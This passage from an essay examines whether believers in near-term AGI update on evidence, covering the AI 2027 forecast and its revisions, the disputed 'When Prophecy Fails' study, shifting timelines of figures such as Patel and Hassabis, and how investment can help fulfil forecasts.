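If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, its forecast could still support opposite decisions. An AI leader might treat it as a reason to raise more money, while Lifland and colleagues conclude that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Erdil, who expects full automation 13 years later than they do, works at a frontier lab and thinks it is too early to pause.

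As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision also depends on what people value, what they can do and how much risk they will accept.

Facts bear on the belief that AGI matters more than anything else. If AI starts to cure common diseases, anyone who cares about health will have more reason to want it. But no benchmark can show how to weigh a cure for people who are ill now against a small risk to everyone, or whether great wealth would make up for the loss of meaningful work. Even someone who had correctly predicted every AI result since 2009 could be wrong about these questions.

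The role belief, that "we" should be the ones to build AI, is partly a claim about what would happen otherwise. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately released computer-checked proofs of the same 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. If either company had not existed, mathematicians might have had the result that day anyway. The coincidence supports the founders' premise that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, but it weakens any claim that progress depends on their company in particular. The companies' rivalry may have sped up both proofs, though, in which case each would have been slower without the other. The case for founding Anthropic depends on which company is safer, and the coincidence provides no evidence about that.

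### When Prophecy Fails

A well-known theory predicts that true believers will become more convinced when they turn out to be wrong. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists, who had joined the group covertly, reported that its members then believed more firmly than ever and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided.

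Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they see. They can reduce the discomfort by persuading others to share the belief. If AI leaders behaved this way, missing a predicted date would make them more committed, and evidence would have little influence on their decisions.

The case now looks unreliable. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group sought converts before the predicted flood, and one leading member, a doctor at a university health centre, lost his job for trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group broke up. Kelly also found that later researchers mostly failed to reproduce the original result. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, won fewer converts after their predictions failed.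 Scholars may have got the wrong impression because groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that dissolve.

Kelly accuses the psychologists of knowingly misrepresenting what they saw. *When Criticism Fails* (Baggio and Amouroux, 2026) replies that the archives can't establish intent. It cites notes in which Riecken, whom the group treated as a spiritual authority, kept refusing to deliver messages from the aliens. But Baggio and Amouroux accept that the book may be distorted and that Kelly's broader argument may be correct, so their dispute with him is mostly about the psychologists' honesty. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case, and a critic quoted in The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* thinks Kelly exaggerates the damage to it.

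Other movements also lost members after their prophecies failed. *When Rituals Fail* gives the example of the Millerites, a nineteenth-century American movement that many followers left after the world did not end on the predicted day. We should therefore not assume that AI leaders would keep their faith through a clear failure. Their confidence has survived several missed dates, but AI kept improving while they waited, whereas the Chicago group waiting for flying saucers had no such progress to see.

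### Who has changed their mind

Believers have sometimes revised their forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superintelligence in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, AI Futures Project acknowledged that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress was higher than its model had predicted. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a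 4% chance of such a large speedup by then.

Someone who held a belief regardless of the evidence would probably not publish such a calculation. But the forecasters who published this one would gain credibility from admitting mistakes, while a chief executive who did the same might lose investors.

Several relative sceptics have moved towards the believers. Dwarkesh Patel once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he said he expected it by 2030. He was impressed by AI's work in mathematics and by signs that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic had reported, for example, that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel,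 2026), Patel still defends his long-standing argument that AI is less useful because it learns poorly on the job. He changed his forecast because he came to think that AI could automate AI research despite this weakness.

Erdil also seems to have shortened his timeline. He and Tamay Besiroglu once appeared in a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and 2040 is only 14 years away. However, the title may refer to a different milestone from full automation.

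These changes are not fully independent. Patel published his essay three days after the AI Futures Project's update, and both relied on METR's study of a single company, Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration there, both forecasts would be too early. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping with significant parts of the essay.

The leaders are harder to judge. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, a narrower range than before. This is a reasonable response to the year's results. Musk, whose predicted date proved wrong, now says that the singularity has begun, which is harder to check. Sceptics can also change their claims in this way, as when someone who used to say that AI would never solve a great mathematical problem now says that only asking new questions counts.

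No AI leader has faced several years in which more spending failed to produce better models, so we cannot tell from their continued investment whether they would stop investing if the evidence turned against it.

### Forecasts that pay for themselves

Believers also helped produce the evidence that now supports their beliefs. Their early money paid for the labs that built the models, as scholars of expectations would predict. They therefore deserve less credit as forecasters than people who made the same predictions but had no part in fulfilling them.

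Spending money on a belief does not always make it true. Meta spent more than $70 billion on Zuckerberg's metaverse, and most people stayed away. The AI labs spent heavily to test whether more computing power would produce more capable AI, and the test could have failed. Believers in scaling probably brought the results forward, perhaps by years, but their belief was not the reason scaling worked.

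Money may now affect when AGI arrives more directly, because companies can spend it on AI that does their research. Between the beginning of summer 2026 and the end of August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI the most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. If AI's research work speeds up progress as much as METR estimates, an investor who expects AGI in 2027 and pays for more of that work makes that date more likely.

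People who believe a forecast can also prevent it from coming true. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes no substantial slowdown, but the group is asking for one. If companies slow down and no disaster follows, sceptics can say the danger was imaginary, and believers can say the warning worked.
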